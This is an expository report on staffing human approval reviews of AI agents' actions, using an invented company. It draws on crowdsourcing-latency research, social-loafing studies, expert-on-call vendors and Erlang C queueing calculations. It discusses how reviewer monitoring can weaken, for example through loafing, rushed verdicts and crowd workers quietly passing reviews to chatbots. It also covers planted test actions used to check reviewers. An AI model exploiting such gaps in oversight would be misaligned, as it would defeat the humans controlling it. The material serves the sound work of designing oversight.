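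Time pressure can weaken any voting rule. Huang, Lasecki and colleagues ran Chorus, a chat assistant whose replies came from online workers, and described it in *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2016). A reply normally needed support from 40% of the workers present, but the system skipped the vote when only one or two had arrived, so that users wouldn't wait too long. This occasionally let a malicious worker's message through. Workers who voted for almost everything also lowered the quality of replies. On subjective questions, workers often couldn't agree, and more votes wouldn't have produced a right answer. If reviewers disagree because the company's policy is unclear, whoever is responsible for the policy should decide.

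### Who answers for the verdict

A combined verdict may leave no reviewer feeling responsible. If any of three people can block a payment, each may assume that the other two will catch a mistake. Psychologists call this tendency to make less effort in a group "social loafing".

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, found that people checked less when they believed they shared the work with a partner. In a simulated chemical plant, 36 participants did three tasks at once, including checking an automated system's decisions. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions. The average was 85 among those who believed that a partner was checking the same decisions and that only the team's result counted. Together, two partners covered 125, which wasn't significantly more than one person alone.

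*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two later experiments in which people sharing the task detected 25% fewer failures, and teams again did no better than individuals. But when participants expected feedback on their own performance, they worked about as hard as people working alone, and teams had an advantage over individuals.

Cymek and colleagues also cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. If the loss is 15 percentage points and one person catches 90%, two people together catch 94% and five catch only 83%.

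Other experiments found less loafing. Cymek's letter searchers worked as hard in pairs as alone when they couldn't see each other's marks. In another experiment, the second searcher saw marks supposedly made by a reliable partner. Second searchers spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first searchers, but this wasn't significantly less time than people working alone spent. They also raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still found more letters than individuals did. Studies of two radiologists reading the same mammogram are also mixed. Some found a small gain in cancers detected, while others found no gain or one that false alarms outweighed.

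The difference may be that the letter searchers had only one task, while the chemical plant operators had three and could put the effort they saved on one into the others. An on-call reviewer who handles one case at a time is closer to the letter searchers, while one who watches several queues may behave more like the plant operators.

People may also loaf when their partner is a machine. *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (Talking Logistics, 2023) describes an experiment in which people checking circuit boards after a robot found an average of 3.3 of five defects, while people working alone found 4.2. According to the British Psychological Society, those working with the robot looked less attentively but believed they had taken responsibility for the task. Human reviewers may likewise miss more problems if a company tells them that an automated reviewer has already examined an action.

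The invented company should therefore hide each reviewer's verdict from the others until all have answered, record each verdict under the reviewer's name, and tell each reviewer how they did on planted tests. This feedback would come slowly, because each reviewer sees few tests, but in the chemical-plant experiments just expecting feedback was enough.

One named person should also answer for the combined verdict. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* argues that diffusion of responsibility is weaker when people have different roles or give up different amounts by acting. It cites a field experiment in which participants heard someone fall from a ladder. Trained nurses were equally likely to help whether or not another person was present, while students were less likely to help when someone else was there. A lead reviewer with a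 distinct role might feel similarly obliged to act. The lead needs the authority to hold an action that everyone else has approved, and enough time to look into it. Otherwise, the lead will be blamed for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent.

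## Recruiting reviewers within seconds

The invented company's agents have to wait until somebody opens the case, however the company divides its reviews and combines the verdicts. Around 2010, this wait was often the longest part of a crowdsourced job. Soylent's workers, for example, took far longer to accept its tasks than to do them. By 2012, researchers could get a worker's attention in half a second, but only for a very simple game and with the worker already waiting.

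### Keeping workers busy until a question arrives

VizWiz was a phone app that answered blind people's questions about their surroundings. The user took a photo and asked something aloud, such as which of two cans held corn. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk typed answers, and the phone read them out. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) describes quikTurkit, the software behind the app, which started recruiting workers before the user had finished asking.

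Workers on Mechanical Turk found jobs through a searchable list, and many sorted it to show the newest first. quikTurkit kept posting fresh copies of its job to stay near the top. It posted up to 64 times as many copies as it needed, with two titles and three rates of pay, to fill more of the first page. It began recruiting as soon as someone opened the app. Users took 78 seconds on average to take the photo, record the question and send both, which gave workers time to arrive.

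Workers who arrived before a new question came in answered old ones. Each job contained three questions, and a new question went to the front of the queue, so the next worker to finish an old one received it. Workers took 36 seconds per question on average, so any one of them would be free about 18 seconds after a new question arrived.

In the first trial, 11 blind people asked 82 questions. The first answer to each question took 133 seconds on average and was right 87% of the time, counting accurate explanations of why a photo was unusable. Each question cost about 7 cents. Workers responded in 106 seconds when the photo showed what the user wanted to know and 170 seconds when it didn't, so clear requests probably save time.

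In a second trial, quikTurkit kept about eight workers busy for a whole day. Three users asked 15 questions and got a correct answer after 27 seconds on average. Together, the workers cost $4.67 an hour, or about $112 for the day and $7.50 per question. Bigham and colleagues calculated that the same workers could have given 700 answers an hour at less than a cent each, so a standing pool is cheap per question only if enough people use it.

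Between requests, the invented company's reviewers can do useful work by auditing actions that the software has cleared. But an audit takes four minutes, and reviewers would have to put it aside when a new request arrives and return to it later. If the only available reviewer were in the middle of an audit, the request would otherwise wait two minutes on average.

### Paying people to wait

Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011), in *Crowds in Two Seconds*, dropped most of the old tasks and paid people to be available. Workers accepted a job in advance, left a browser tab open and did whatever they liked until a task arrived, when the tab showed a pop-up message and played a chime. They usually earned between half a cent and one cent a minute for waiting. A group of workers hired this way is called a retainer pool.

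To find out how long people would stay alert, the researchers had 280 workers complete 1,545 short tasks of clicking on the verbs in a paragraph. Each worker knew the maximum wait, and the task appeared at a random moment before then.

| Longest possible wait | Median time to respond | Share who completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 87% |
| 2 minutes | 1.9 seconds | 83% |
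| 5 minutes | 2.2 seconds | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 3.3 seconds | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 10.3 seconds | 49% |

A small bonus reversed much of this decline. In a second experiment with ten-minute waits, some workers were offered an extra three cents for responding within two seconds. Their median response time was 1.7 seconds, compared with 3.0 for workers without the bonus, and 86% of them completed the task, compared with 77%. The researchers also offered Tetris to keep workers at their screens, but few played it and it helped only a little.

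Even with the bonus, about one person in seven didn't finish the task. Bernstein, Karger and colleagues (2012), in *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing*, suggest that if someone doesn't respond within a few seconds, the software should alert a second person, then a third. They also suggest letting workers subscribe to the kinds of task they like, so the software can invite them into the pool instead of waiting for them to find the job in a list.

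Split reviews are harder to staff this quickly because they need several people at once. If each person has a 75% chance of responding within three seconds, independently of the others, the chance that all four reviewers of a split case respond in time is only 32%. The company would have to alert more reviewers than it needs and send any extras back to waiting.

### Calling people back before the task is ready

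The 2012 paper also tested hiding the remaining delay by alerting people before a task was ready. They came back, saw a "Loading" screen and started as soon as the task appeared.

In this test, 50 workers played 373 rounds of whack-a-mole, clicking on a picture of a mole when it appeared on one of nine mounds of dirt. In each round, they spent a minute on call, responded to an alert and then watched the loading screen for up to 20 seconds. The median time from the mole's appearance to the first movement of the mouse towards it was 0.50 seconds. Without early recall, the median time from the alert to that movement was 1.36 seconds. Workers reacted about as quickly after 20 seconds at the loading screen as straight after arriving.

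The experiment measured attention, not judgement, so its result is not evidence that a person could assess a payment in half a second. Anyone can see where a mole is, and the researchers threw out the rounds in which a worker clicked on the wrong mound. They also acknowledged that people might be less attentive during a less fun task.

For the invented company, saving 0.86 seconds on a four-minute review would make no practical difference. The company would also find it hard to time the alerts from the average rate of requests. With 120 requests an hour arriving at random, the chance of one arriving in any ten-second period is 28%, so most reviewers who came back early would find nothing to review.

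But the company's software can often predict a request. An agent that has opened eight invoices and started looking up bank accounts will probably propose some payments soon. If the software alerted a reviewer at that point, they could read the background while the agent finished. In the earlier example, learning the task took 20 seconds of the four minutes, so the agent would wait 220 seconds instead of 240. Some agents would never submit the request, which would waste the reviewer's time.

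### Chorus and the cost of being always available

Chorus, the chat assistant whose replies came from online workers, showed how hard it was to offer these speeds to the public. In its first month, in 2016, 59 volunteers held 320 conversations with it. Huang and colleagues report that the first reply took 72 seconds on average. The first reply came within 30 seconds in 25% of conversations, within one minute in 60% and within two minutes in 88%. These figures leave out the first week, when workers didn't yet know the job. In rare cases, Mechanical Turk took 20 to 30 minutes to supply a worker.

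The 72 seconds include the time workers spent writing the reply, so the first worker must have arrived somewhat sooner. But Chorus was much slower than the laboratory systems, mainly because the researchers couldn't afford a permanent retainer pool. They calculated that keeping ten people waiting around the clock at 40 cents an hour each, plus Amazon's fee, would cost $115.20 a day, or about $3,500 a month. At $20 an hour each, without the fee, it would cost about $144,000 a month.

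Chorus advertised ten places whenever a conversation began. If the conversation ended before all ten were taken, workers who took the remaining places were paid to wait for half an hour. The reported cost of $28.90 a day excludes bonuses. With bonuses, each conversation cost $5.05, for a total of about $52 a day. A later version cut the cost to $2.29 per conversation, but the average wait for a reply rose to 110 seconds.

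In *A 10-Month-Long Deployment Study of On-Demand Recruiting for Low-Latency Crowdsourcing*, Huang and Bigham (2017) followed Chorus through another 745 conversations. Chorus now called back waiting workers and advertised enough additional places to bring the total to about eight. In most months, more than 80% of waiting workers returned within the 20-second limit. The average response took 7.7 seconds, including workers whose task was ready when they arrived.

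Half of the conversations began when no worker was waiting, so the software had to recruit from the marketplace. When it advertised eight places, the first worker arrived within 80 seconds 79% of the time. Yet 46% of the jobs that workers accepted ended without a conversation to join. Because requests don't arrive evenly, a service can have too few workers at some times and idle workers at others.

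The study measured only whether workers arrived, not how well they did the job. It also surveyed 101 of them, and 79% said they usually did other paid tasks while waiting. That may be harmless for casual chat, but a reviewer who interrupts another task to judge a database command may need time to concentrate, and a quick click on the alert doesn't show that they are concentrating.

VizWiz made a similar compromise when it opened to the public. Huang and colleagues report that it saved money by collecting fewer answers to each question and making users wait longer, and that it had helped answer more than 100,000 questions by 2016.

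All of these systems recruited through Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Its workers also became unavailable through Amazon Augmented AI, a service that companies used to add human review to automated systems. Before the closure, TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* reported that some insurance and travel firms still relied on the marketplace and were hurrying to find replacements.

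Other platforms can still pay people to wait, send them alerts and call them back early. But the figures for how quickly new workers arrived come from one very large marketplace, where people were already looking for tasks. A company that recruits elsewhere would have to measure its own arrival times.

### Services that connect agents to experts

Newer services connect agents with specialists instead of an anonymous crowd. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving agents access to tools. An agent can then ask a person for help in much the same way it searches a database.

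Humwork promises the fastest access to experts. According to Y Combinator's *Humwork*, an agent that gets stuck can reach a verified engineer, lawyer, designer or other expert in under 30 seconds. The expert talks to the agent directly, and the answer goes into the agent's context. The notice describes the product as live. Y Combinator listed the two-person company, founded in 2025, as active in April 2026. TestingCatalog's *Humwork A2P marketplace connects AI agents with experts* repeats the 30-second figure and describes it as the time taken to match an agent with an expert.

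Humwork's claim that it can provide an expert within 30 seconds is plausible, since the retainer experiments brought people back much faster. But the people in those experiments were interchangeable, while Humwork offers several professions and needs someone from each on call at all times to meet its target. The launch notice doesn't give the number of experts or how often Humwork meets that target.

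Tendem, from the data-labelling company Toloka, is designed for longer jobs. An AI agent does the routine work, and a human expert supervises and corrects it. Toloka says in *Human-in-the-loop for AI agents* that most tasks finish within hours and that the customer's agent can do other work in the meantime. Some passages on the page put the network at more than 10,000 experts, and another puts it at more than 20,000.

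In *Tendem* (2025), Toloka compared its own service, Tendem, with freelancers on the hiring site Upwork by running 94 assignments, such as market research and data collection, through both. Tendem took a median of 2.6 hours to connect the customer with someone and about 16.5 hours in total, while Upwork took 4.6 hours and 35 hours. Raters who didn't know which service had produced each result judged 74.5% of Tendem's to be good, compared with 53.2% of the freelancers'.

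Toloka had an interest in the outcome. It recruited the raters from its own professional network, used one rater per task, and generally hired the cheapest freelancer with an acceptable record. The assignments were also far larger than approving an action, so the test doesn't show how fast Tendem could handle an approval. But a service that takes hours to connect is unsuitable for blocking reviews. Someone also has to approve a quote before paid work starts, according to AI Agent Store, a directory that still listed Tendem in late August 2026.

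Other companies fall between these two, or don't compete on speed. Pearl says one of its 12,000 experts will check an AI system's answer "in minutes", at any time of day. This is closer to a review than Humwork's service, although the expert checks an answer to a customer's question rather than an agent's action. Terac's *The Expert Labor MCP* advertises identity-verified experts for code review and judgement calls, and charges only for completed work. If its customers don't pay for waiting time, Terac would have to pay to keep anyone on call.

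All of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the products, so the invented company should run a trial before relying on any of them. It could send 100 requests at random times, including nights and weekends, and record when an expert connected, when the verdict arrived and whether it was right. Some requests should be planted bad actions. If an expert connected on time for all 100 requests, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of requests would be late under similar conditions.

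### From connection to verdict

The total wait for an answer includes the reviewer's work as well as the 30-second connection. A few minutes is a more realistic estimate, since according to Humwork's launch notice, that is enough time for a good engineer to diagnose some of the problems that trap agents.

In the early experiments, recruitment also took up little of the total time once people were on call. Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues built Puppeteer, a tool that let an artist ask a crowd to arrange cartoon figures in lively poses. Someone started moving a figure 2.1 seconds after the request, but the first finished figure took 25 seconds.

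Reviews at the invented company take four minutes, so if a reviewer opens the case after 72 seconds, the agent gets its verdict after 312 seconds. Cutting the connection time to 30 seconds would reduce the agent's wait to 270 seconds, and cutting it to two seconds would reduce the wait to 242. Getting from 72 seconds to 30 may be worth paying for, particularly since the company has promised to start 95% of reviews within a minute. The further cut to two seconds would shorten the agent's wait by only about 10%.

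The work itself can also go faster, though quality may suffer. In the same 2011 paper, Bernstein and colleagues tested Adrenaline, a camera app that recorded a ten-second video and had a crowd choose the best frame. In one version, five people picked frames independently and eight others voted on the three fastest choices, which took a median of 42 seconds. In another, the software tracked which part of the video each person was looking at. Once a third of them had stayed near the same point for two seconds, it limited everyone to that part of the video. This took 12 seconds, less time than even the fastest individual typically needed.

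The people who had shot the videos rated the slower method's photos 6.6 out of 9 on average, and the faster method's 5.8. Their ratings varied too much to be sure of the difference, but the researchers saw the faster method settle on a frame before people had looked around properly. That hardly matters for a holiday photo, but reviewers of an agent's record could make the same mistake if they all focus on the first suspicious step and never reach the dangerous one.

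Bernstein and colleagues considered giving workers short deadlines, but in their experience these caused stress and poor results. The company should therefore record when each request arrived, when a reviewer opened it and when they gave a verdict. If it recorded only the first two times, a provider could look excellent even if its reviewers rushed their verdicts or delayed them after opening the cases.

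### Open crowds, vetted panels and employed staff

The company can draw its reviewers from an open crowd, where almost anyone can sign up, a vetted panel of people who have passed some kind of test, or its own staff. They compare roughly as follows:

| | Open crowd | Vetted panel | Employed staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds if people are paid to wait; otherwise a minute or two, and occasionally half an hour | From 30 seconds to several hours, by the providers' own account | Seconds during a shift; possibly the next morning outside it |
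| Skill | Unknown at first | Tested, but perhaps not on this kind of review | Whatever the company hires and trains for |
| Knowledge of the client | Almost none | Little, unless the same people return | The most |

An open crowd suits checks that anyone can make from what is on the screen, such as whether the links in a bulk email work. It is a poor choice for judging a payment or a database command, because workers may lack the skill and may also hand the work to an AI. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study which found that up to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to do their jobs. If a reviewer pastes each action into a chatbot, the company is paying for a second automated reviewer and may wrongly believe that a person has checked the action. Some Chorus workers also misbehaved, which is another reason to test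 people before letting them review anything important.

A vetted panel makes more sense for specialist questions that come up too rarely to justify a full-time employee. Toloka argues that asking the agent's own user works only if the user knows enough to answer, and that a compliance question should go to a compliance expert. This holds for questions about the law, but much less for questions about the company, such as whether anyone still uses a particular database table.

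Better records can narrow this gap. Chorus showed each new worker the user's earlier conversations and a board of important facts, such as the user's location. A review service could keep similar notes about each client and send that client's cases to the same few reviewers whenever possible. But longer notes take more time to read, and limiting each client to a few reviewers makes it harder to find one who is free.

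Employed staff start with much of this knowledge and can ask a colleague about the rest. A company that uses its own staff also doesn't have to build all the software itself. For example, ToolUniverse's *Human Expert Feedback System*, from a Harvard laboratory, sends an AI system's questions to human experts through a server that its users run themselves. The main drawback is the cost of covering nights and weekends, since keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes at least 42 full-time employees.

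How much money a company wastes by paying reviewers to wait depends on how busy they are. The invented company's ten reviewers would each be busy for 48 minutes of every hour, so it would pay each of them for only 12 minutes of waiting. A smaller company with five requests an hour would need only 20 minutes of work from a single reviewer and would pay for 40 minutes of waiting. It would do better to share a panel with other companies, at least at night, even though those reviewers would know less about its business.

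For the invented company, employed staff look like the best choice for most blocking reviews. It could add a vetted panel for legal, tax and security questions, and use an open crowd only for simple checks that reveal nothing confidential. When a decision depends on what someone in the company wants or knows, the software should send it directly to that person. If they are asleep and the action can wait, waiting until morning is usually better than getting a stranger's guess in 30 seconds.

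## Calculating how many reviewers to keep on call

Ten reviewers can handle the invented company's 120 requests an hour without exceeding its workload limit, but they can't start 95% of them within 60 seconds. Requests arrive at random, so five may come in one minute and none in the next, and reviewers can't save the free time from a quiet minute for a busy one. The company therefore needs extra reviewers, and it can estimate how many using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

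### From load to headcount

Two requests arrive each minute and each takes four minutes to review, so the load is 2 × 4 = 8 busy reviewers on average. Exactly eight reviewers would never catch up for long, because requests queue up during busy periods and reviewers can't recover the time they spend idle during quiet ones.

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out how many more are needed in the early twentieth century, when telephone companies had the same problem with calls. His Erlang C formula gives the probability that a new request finds everyone busy and has to wait:

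C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X), where X = (a^c / c!) × c/(c − a)

Here a is the load, c is the number of reviewers on duty, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The formula works only if c is larger than a. The probability of waiting longer than a time t is then:

C × e^(−(c − a)t/m)

where m is the average length of a review and e is about 2.718. With 12 reviewers and a load of 8, X is 430 and the other terms in the denominator add up to 2,647, so C is about 14%. For a wait of more than one minute, the second formula multiplies this by e^(−1), or 0.37, which gives 5.1%. Twelve reviewers therefore start 94.9% of requests within 60 seconds.

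| Reviewers on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait | Started within 60 seconds | Time each reviewer is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 65% | 157 seconds | 49.1% | 89% |
| 10 | 41% | 49 seconds | 75.2% | 80% |
| 11 | 24% | 20 seconds | 88.4% | 73% |
| 12 | 14% | 8 seconds | 94.9% | 67% |
| 13 | 8% | 4 seconds | 97.8% | 62% |
| 14 | 4% | 2 seconds | 99.1% | 57% |

With ten reviewers, the average wait is only 49 seconds, but a quarter of requests still start late. The number of reviewers needed also depends on the target. *Forecasting time series of inhomogeneous Poisson processes* (2008) describes an older call-centre standard of answering 80% of calls within 20 seconds, and 11 reviewers would be enough to meet it.

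Before counting test actions, 12 reviewers miss the company's target by a tenth of a percentage point. The company also plants six test actions an hour, which raise the load to 8.4. At that load, 12 reviewers start 92.5% of requests on time and 13 start 96.7%, so the company should keep 13 on duty.

The company pays thirteen reviewers for a total of 780 minutes an hour to complete 120 reviews, or 6.5 minutes for each four-minute review. At $20 an hour, a review costs $2.17, of which 83 cents pays for waiting. Reviewers could use 96 of the roughly 300 idle minutes for the 24 audits an hour suggested earlier, provided they put an audit aside when a request arrives.

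The company can also calculate how much a late start must cost to justify hiring each additional reviewer. The thirteenth reviewer prevents about 3.6 late starts an hour, so at $20 an hour that person is worth hiring if a late start costs the company more than about $5.60. The fourteenth prevents only 1.6 more an hour, so a late start would have to cost more than about $13.

Keeping 13 people on duty around the clock takes 55 full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, not counting breaks or holidays. *Telephone Call Centers* (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, 2003) gives the example of a centre that employs 200 people to keep 100 on the phones, because each spends only half the day taking calls. If the company's reviewers also spent half of each shift on other work, it would need about 110 employees.

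### What Erlang C leaves out

According to Gans and colleagues, Erlang C is the simplest and most widely used model of a call centre, but it is too simple for many call centres. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any reviewer can take any request, and that nobody gives up waiting. It also assumes that review times follow a particular distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. In *Does the Erlang C model fit in real call centers?*, Robbins, Medeiros and Harrison compared Erlang C's predictions with a simulation that relaxed many of these assumptions, and found significant errors in the predictions.

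Erlang C assumes that everyone in the queue waits until they are served. This is less of a flaw for agents than for telephone callers, who sometimes hang up and so shorten the queue for everyone else. An agent in a blocking review normally keeps waiting unless the company sets a time limit. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, uses Erlang C to plan human approvals and has the software refuse an action if nobody answers in time.

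Very uneven review times are a bigger problem. *Diffusion approximation for efficiency-driven queues* (2015) tested a related formula, which allows for callers hanging up, on simulated call centres running close to full capacity. When call lengths varied much more than the formula assumed, the staffing it recommended achieved service levels of 74.4% and 70.9%, both below the target. A company whose reviews usually take two minutes but occasionally take 40 could have the same problem.

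This also means that speeding up the average review may not shorten the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams that use AI help for some tasks, and shows that the average human time per task can fall while the average wait rises. For example, an AI summary might save a minute on most reviews but occasionally mislead a reviewer into a half-hour investigation. Other agents' requests would have to wait during those investigations, even if the average review time fell.

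The company also needs to know how many requests to expect. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* points out that the usual staffing rules depend on knowing average demand precisely. Suppose the company receives 96 requests an hour for half of its working day and 144 for the other half. The average is still 120, but 13 reviewers would start only 94% of requests on time, and most of the late ones would fall in the busy half. Moving reviewers from the quiet half to the busy half would help, if the company can predict which half will be busy. Updating the forecast during the day can make it more accurate.

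The automated reviewer's settings affect the forecast as much as the agents' behaviour does. *SARC* argues that a company can't decide which actions to hold without deciding how many people will review them, and that when a queue is saturated, halving the requests can help more than hiring. In the example, halving requests to 60 an hour would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 13 to eight. The number falls by less than half because a smaller queue needs proportionally more spare people.

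### A pool that refills itself

In the 2012 paper that tested calling workers back early, Bernstein and colleagues used a different formula. Erlang C describes a fixed staff, in which each reviewer becomes available again after finishing a case. In the retainer-pool model, a worker leaves the pool when a task arrives, and the system recruits someone new to fill the empty place. The model gives the probability that a task arrives when the pool is empty, using Erlang's loss formula:

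π(c) = (ρ^c / c!) / (1 + ρ + ρ²/2! + … + ρ^c/c!)

In this formula, c is the number of places in the pool, and ρ is the average number of tasks that arrive in the time it takes to recruit one replacement. Earlier experiments on Mechanical Turk recruited about one worker every six seconds. At that speed, ρ would be 0.2 for the invented company, which receives a request every 30 seconds, and a pool of two people would be empty for only 1.6% of requests.

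The two people in this pool are only the ones waiting, so they do not replace the 13 in the earlier calculation. About eight others would be reviewing at any moment, and the service would need an endless supply of already qualified newcomers who could join within seconds. If recruiting each replacement took two minutes, ρ would be 4, and the company would need eight people waiting, in addition to the eight reviewing, to keep the chance of an empty pool below 5%.

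If nobody new can join, each place stays empty for four minutes until its own reviewer returns. Then ρ is 8, and with 13 people the loss formula gives a 3.1% chance that nobody is free. Erlang C gives 7.6% for the same 13 people because it assumes that requests that arrive when everyone is busy join a queue and keep reviewers occupied later. In the retainer model, the system sends those requests elsewhere and recruits a worker specially for each one.

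Bernstein and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of waiting:

s × (c − ρ(1 − π(c)))

Here s is the pay for one person's waiting time, and the rest of the formula is the average number of people waiting. For the pool of two, that average is 1.8. Their waiting time would cost 54 cents an hour at the experiments' rate of half a cent a minute, or $36 an hour if each person earned $20 an hour. Pay for reviews is extra. To choose the pool size, the paper suggests adding the waiting cost to the expected cost of late tasks and picking the size with the lowest total. It compares a late task to a pizza that a delivery company gives away because it took more than half an hour.

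Both formulas assume that people who are waiting will respond. In the earlier retainer experiments, 10 to 20% never did. If 15% of alerts go unanswered, at least 15% of requests won't get a quick start from the first alert, however large the pool is. If the company sends a backup alert after each ten seconds without an answer, and each person's chance of responding doesn't depend on whether the others respond, three alerts in a row will fail for only about one request in 300. But each unanswered alert uses up ten seconds of the promised minute, so the company should track who responds and alert the most reliable people first.

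### Splitting raises the load and bunches the work

The figures so far assume that one person does each review. Suppose the company instead splits every review into four 75-second parts and has three people read each part. Splitting alone raises the work per review from four minutes to five, because each person has to learn what the task is, so the load rises from 8 to 10. Having three people read each part triples the load to 30, not counting the time to combine the answers.

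Each request brings 12 parts at the same instant, then none arrive until the next request. If the company used Erlang C again and treated the parts as 24 unrelated jobs arriving each minute, it would calculate that 33 people can start about 96% of them within 60 seconds. That would be an overestimate, because a pool that can easily handle a steady flow of jobs falls behind when 12 arrive at once and only three people are free.

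In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied how many remote operators are needed to help driverless cars. In their model, a car that expects trouble sends the centre a batch of simulated situations, and operators say what the car should do in each. Doubling the batch size doubled the number of operators needed, while doubling the number of requests increased it by less. They conclude that treating batches as just a higher arrival rate will always lead to too few staff.

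They also give a formula that shows why. With unlimited staff and n jobs in each batch, the variance of the number of busy people is n(n + 1)/2 times the average number of batches that arrive during one job. For the company, n is 12 and about 2.5 batches arrive in 75 seconds, so the variance is 195 and the standard deviation is 14. If the same jobs arrived separately, the standard deviation would be only 5.5. An average of 30 people would be busy either way, but with batches the number would often rise above 40.

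If every part took exactly 75 seconds, reviewers would in effect work in teams of 12, and we could still calculate how many are needed. Three teams (36 people) would start all 12 parts within a minute for 67% of requests, and four teams (48 people) would do so for 97%. Four teams is 15 more people than the Erlang C estimate and nearly four times as many as whole reviews need. At $20 an hour, each request would cost $8, compared with $2.17 for a whole review.

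Real parts take different amounts of time, so the company would need a simulation. A program generates random requests, gives each part a duration taken from records of past reviews, assigns the parts to simulated reviewers and counts how many requests start late. The company can repeat this with 40, 45 or 50 reviewers until it finds the smallest number that meets the target. It might not be able to recruit that many. Bernstein and colleagues found it easy to keep 20 or 30 people waiting at once on Mechanical Turk, but for simple tasks and on a marketplace that has since closed.

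### Waiting for the slowest part

The verdict can be late even if all 12 jobs start on time, because it isn't ready until the slowest job, called the straggler, finishes. If each job has a 95% chance of meeting a deadline, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 meet it is 0.95^12, or 54%. For a 95% chance overall, each job needs a 99.6% chance.

The company can avoid some of this delay by not waiting for a part's third reviewer when the first two agree, because the third vote can't change the majority. The chance that at least two of the three reviewers finish on time is 99.3% for one part and 97% for all four. If the first two disagree, the agent still has to wait for the third.

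In *CLAMShell*, Haas, Wang and colleagues (2015) tackled stragglers in a system that paid online workers to label data. They first looked at about 60,000 tasks in which workers had labelled summaries of medical papers. The fastest worker averaged 28.5 seconds per task, the median worker four minutes, and some workers more than an hour.

CLAMShell dealt with this in two ways. It gave each idle worker a copy of a task that someone else was still working on. It used whichever answer came first, moved the other worker to a new task and paid them for the unfinished work. It also replaced slow workers with people it had recruited and trained in advance, so the pool never had to wait for replacements.

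In live tests, 15 workers sorted pictures of birds and aeroplanes. Assigning the same task to more than one worker made batches finish 2.5 to 5 times as fast, at one to two times the cost. The researchers recommend having no more workers than tasks. When there were three times as many workers as tasks, workers were frustrated by repeatedly losing tasks they had nearly finished, and those who waited longer between tasks were slower to respond.

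Replacing slow workers helped less. In a separate test with pictures of handwritten digits, it made little difference to one-picture tasks, but five-picture tasks finished 1.3 times as fast and ten-picture tasks 1.8 times as fast. It also cut the total cost of these longer tasks by 7 to 16%, because the company running the pool paid for less waiting time. The complete system produced labels about seven times as fast as an ordinary crowd, but part of that gain came from having people ready, since the ordinary crowd had no retainer pool.

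The two methods can interfere with each other. If faster colleagues always finish a slow worker's longest tasks before the worker does, the records contain only that worker's quick tasks. CLAMShell therefore estimates how long the interrupted tasks would have taken the slow worker. For example, if colleagues who average two minutes per task interrupt half of a worker's tasks, the estimate for those tasks is about four minutes.

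Duplicates cause a more serious problem for a review service, because using the first answer conflicts with voting. If two people review the same payment and the service uses the faster verdict, it can approve the payment before a more careful reviewer blocks it. Haas and colleagues keep a task open until it has the required number of answers, and add only one extra person at a time. A task that needs three votes then takes four or five people instead of six. In simulations, this finished batches up to 30% faster than doubling every assignment.

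That preserves the number of votes, but they are still the fastest votes. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment with crowdsourced driving decisions in which the best decisions often came from the operators who took longest. A company that replaced its slowest reviewers might likewise lose the ones who phone the supplier. Haas and colleagues note that the same method could select for quality instead of speed. For reviews of agents' actions, the company should base any replacement of reviewers mainly on planted tests, and use duplicates only when a review has taken far longer than usual.

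### Sharing a pool

Larger pools need proportionally fewer spare reviewers. Ten companies like the invented one would need 130 reviewers if each kept its own 13. If they shared a pool, an average of 80 reviewers would be busy at a time, and a pool of 88 could start about 96% of requests within a minute. One company is often busy while another is quiet, so the same spare reviewers can serve both.

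Call-centre planners use a rule of thumb called square-root staffing:

c = a + β√a

where β depends on the quality of service they want. If the load grows tenfold, the number of spare people has to grow only by the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. Bernstein and colleagues derive a similar result for retainer pools. Going from five spare people at a load of 8, the rule suggests 16 at a load of 80. The companies need only eight because they also allow a 60-second wait, which is generous in a large pool. When all 88 reviewers are busy, one of them finishes about every three seconds, compared with every 18 seconds in a pool of 13.

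Daw and colleagues' estimates for driverless cars show the same effect. With the same target in every city, remote operators would be busy 87% of the time in New York but only 73% in Phoenix, which has about a third of the traffic.

Keeping reviewers busier lowers costs but tires them more. The 88 people in the shared pool would each do 13.6 reviews an hour, which is above the company's limit of 12. Staying within that limit takes 100 people, so sharing saves 30 reviewers instead of 42. Beyond a certain size, fatigue rather than the queue determines how many people a service needs.

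Specialist skills reduce the gain further, because a spare accountant can't review a database command. Suppose half of the invented company's requests concern payments, a quarter databases and a quarter security, and nobody can cover two fields. The company would need eight reviewers for payments, five for databases and five for security, a total of 18 instead of 13. Rare specialities are especially expensive. Six legal questions an hour would require two lawyers on call, each busy a fifth of the time.

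Training some people in two fields recovers part of the saving, but the service then has to decide which requests they take. Bernstein and colleagues show that assigning workers at random among the tasks they can do may leave one type of task short while another has more than enough. They propose an optimisation method that sends flexible workers where they are most needed. Erlang C can't handle overlapping skills like these because it assumes that anyone can take any request. An article from ICMI, a call-centre trade publisher, quotes a seller of simulation software, who had an obvious interest, as saying the formula was "good enough" until centres began to route calls in complex ways.

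If the company's requests fell to 12 an hour at night, it would still need three reviewers to meet the target, and each would be busy only 27% of the time. It would pay for 15 minutes of reviewer time per review instead of 6.5. Sharing reviewers with companies in other time zones would help, provided that each company's reviewers are qualified to judge the others' requests.

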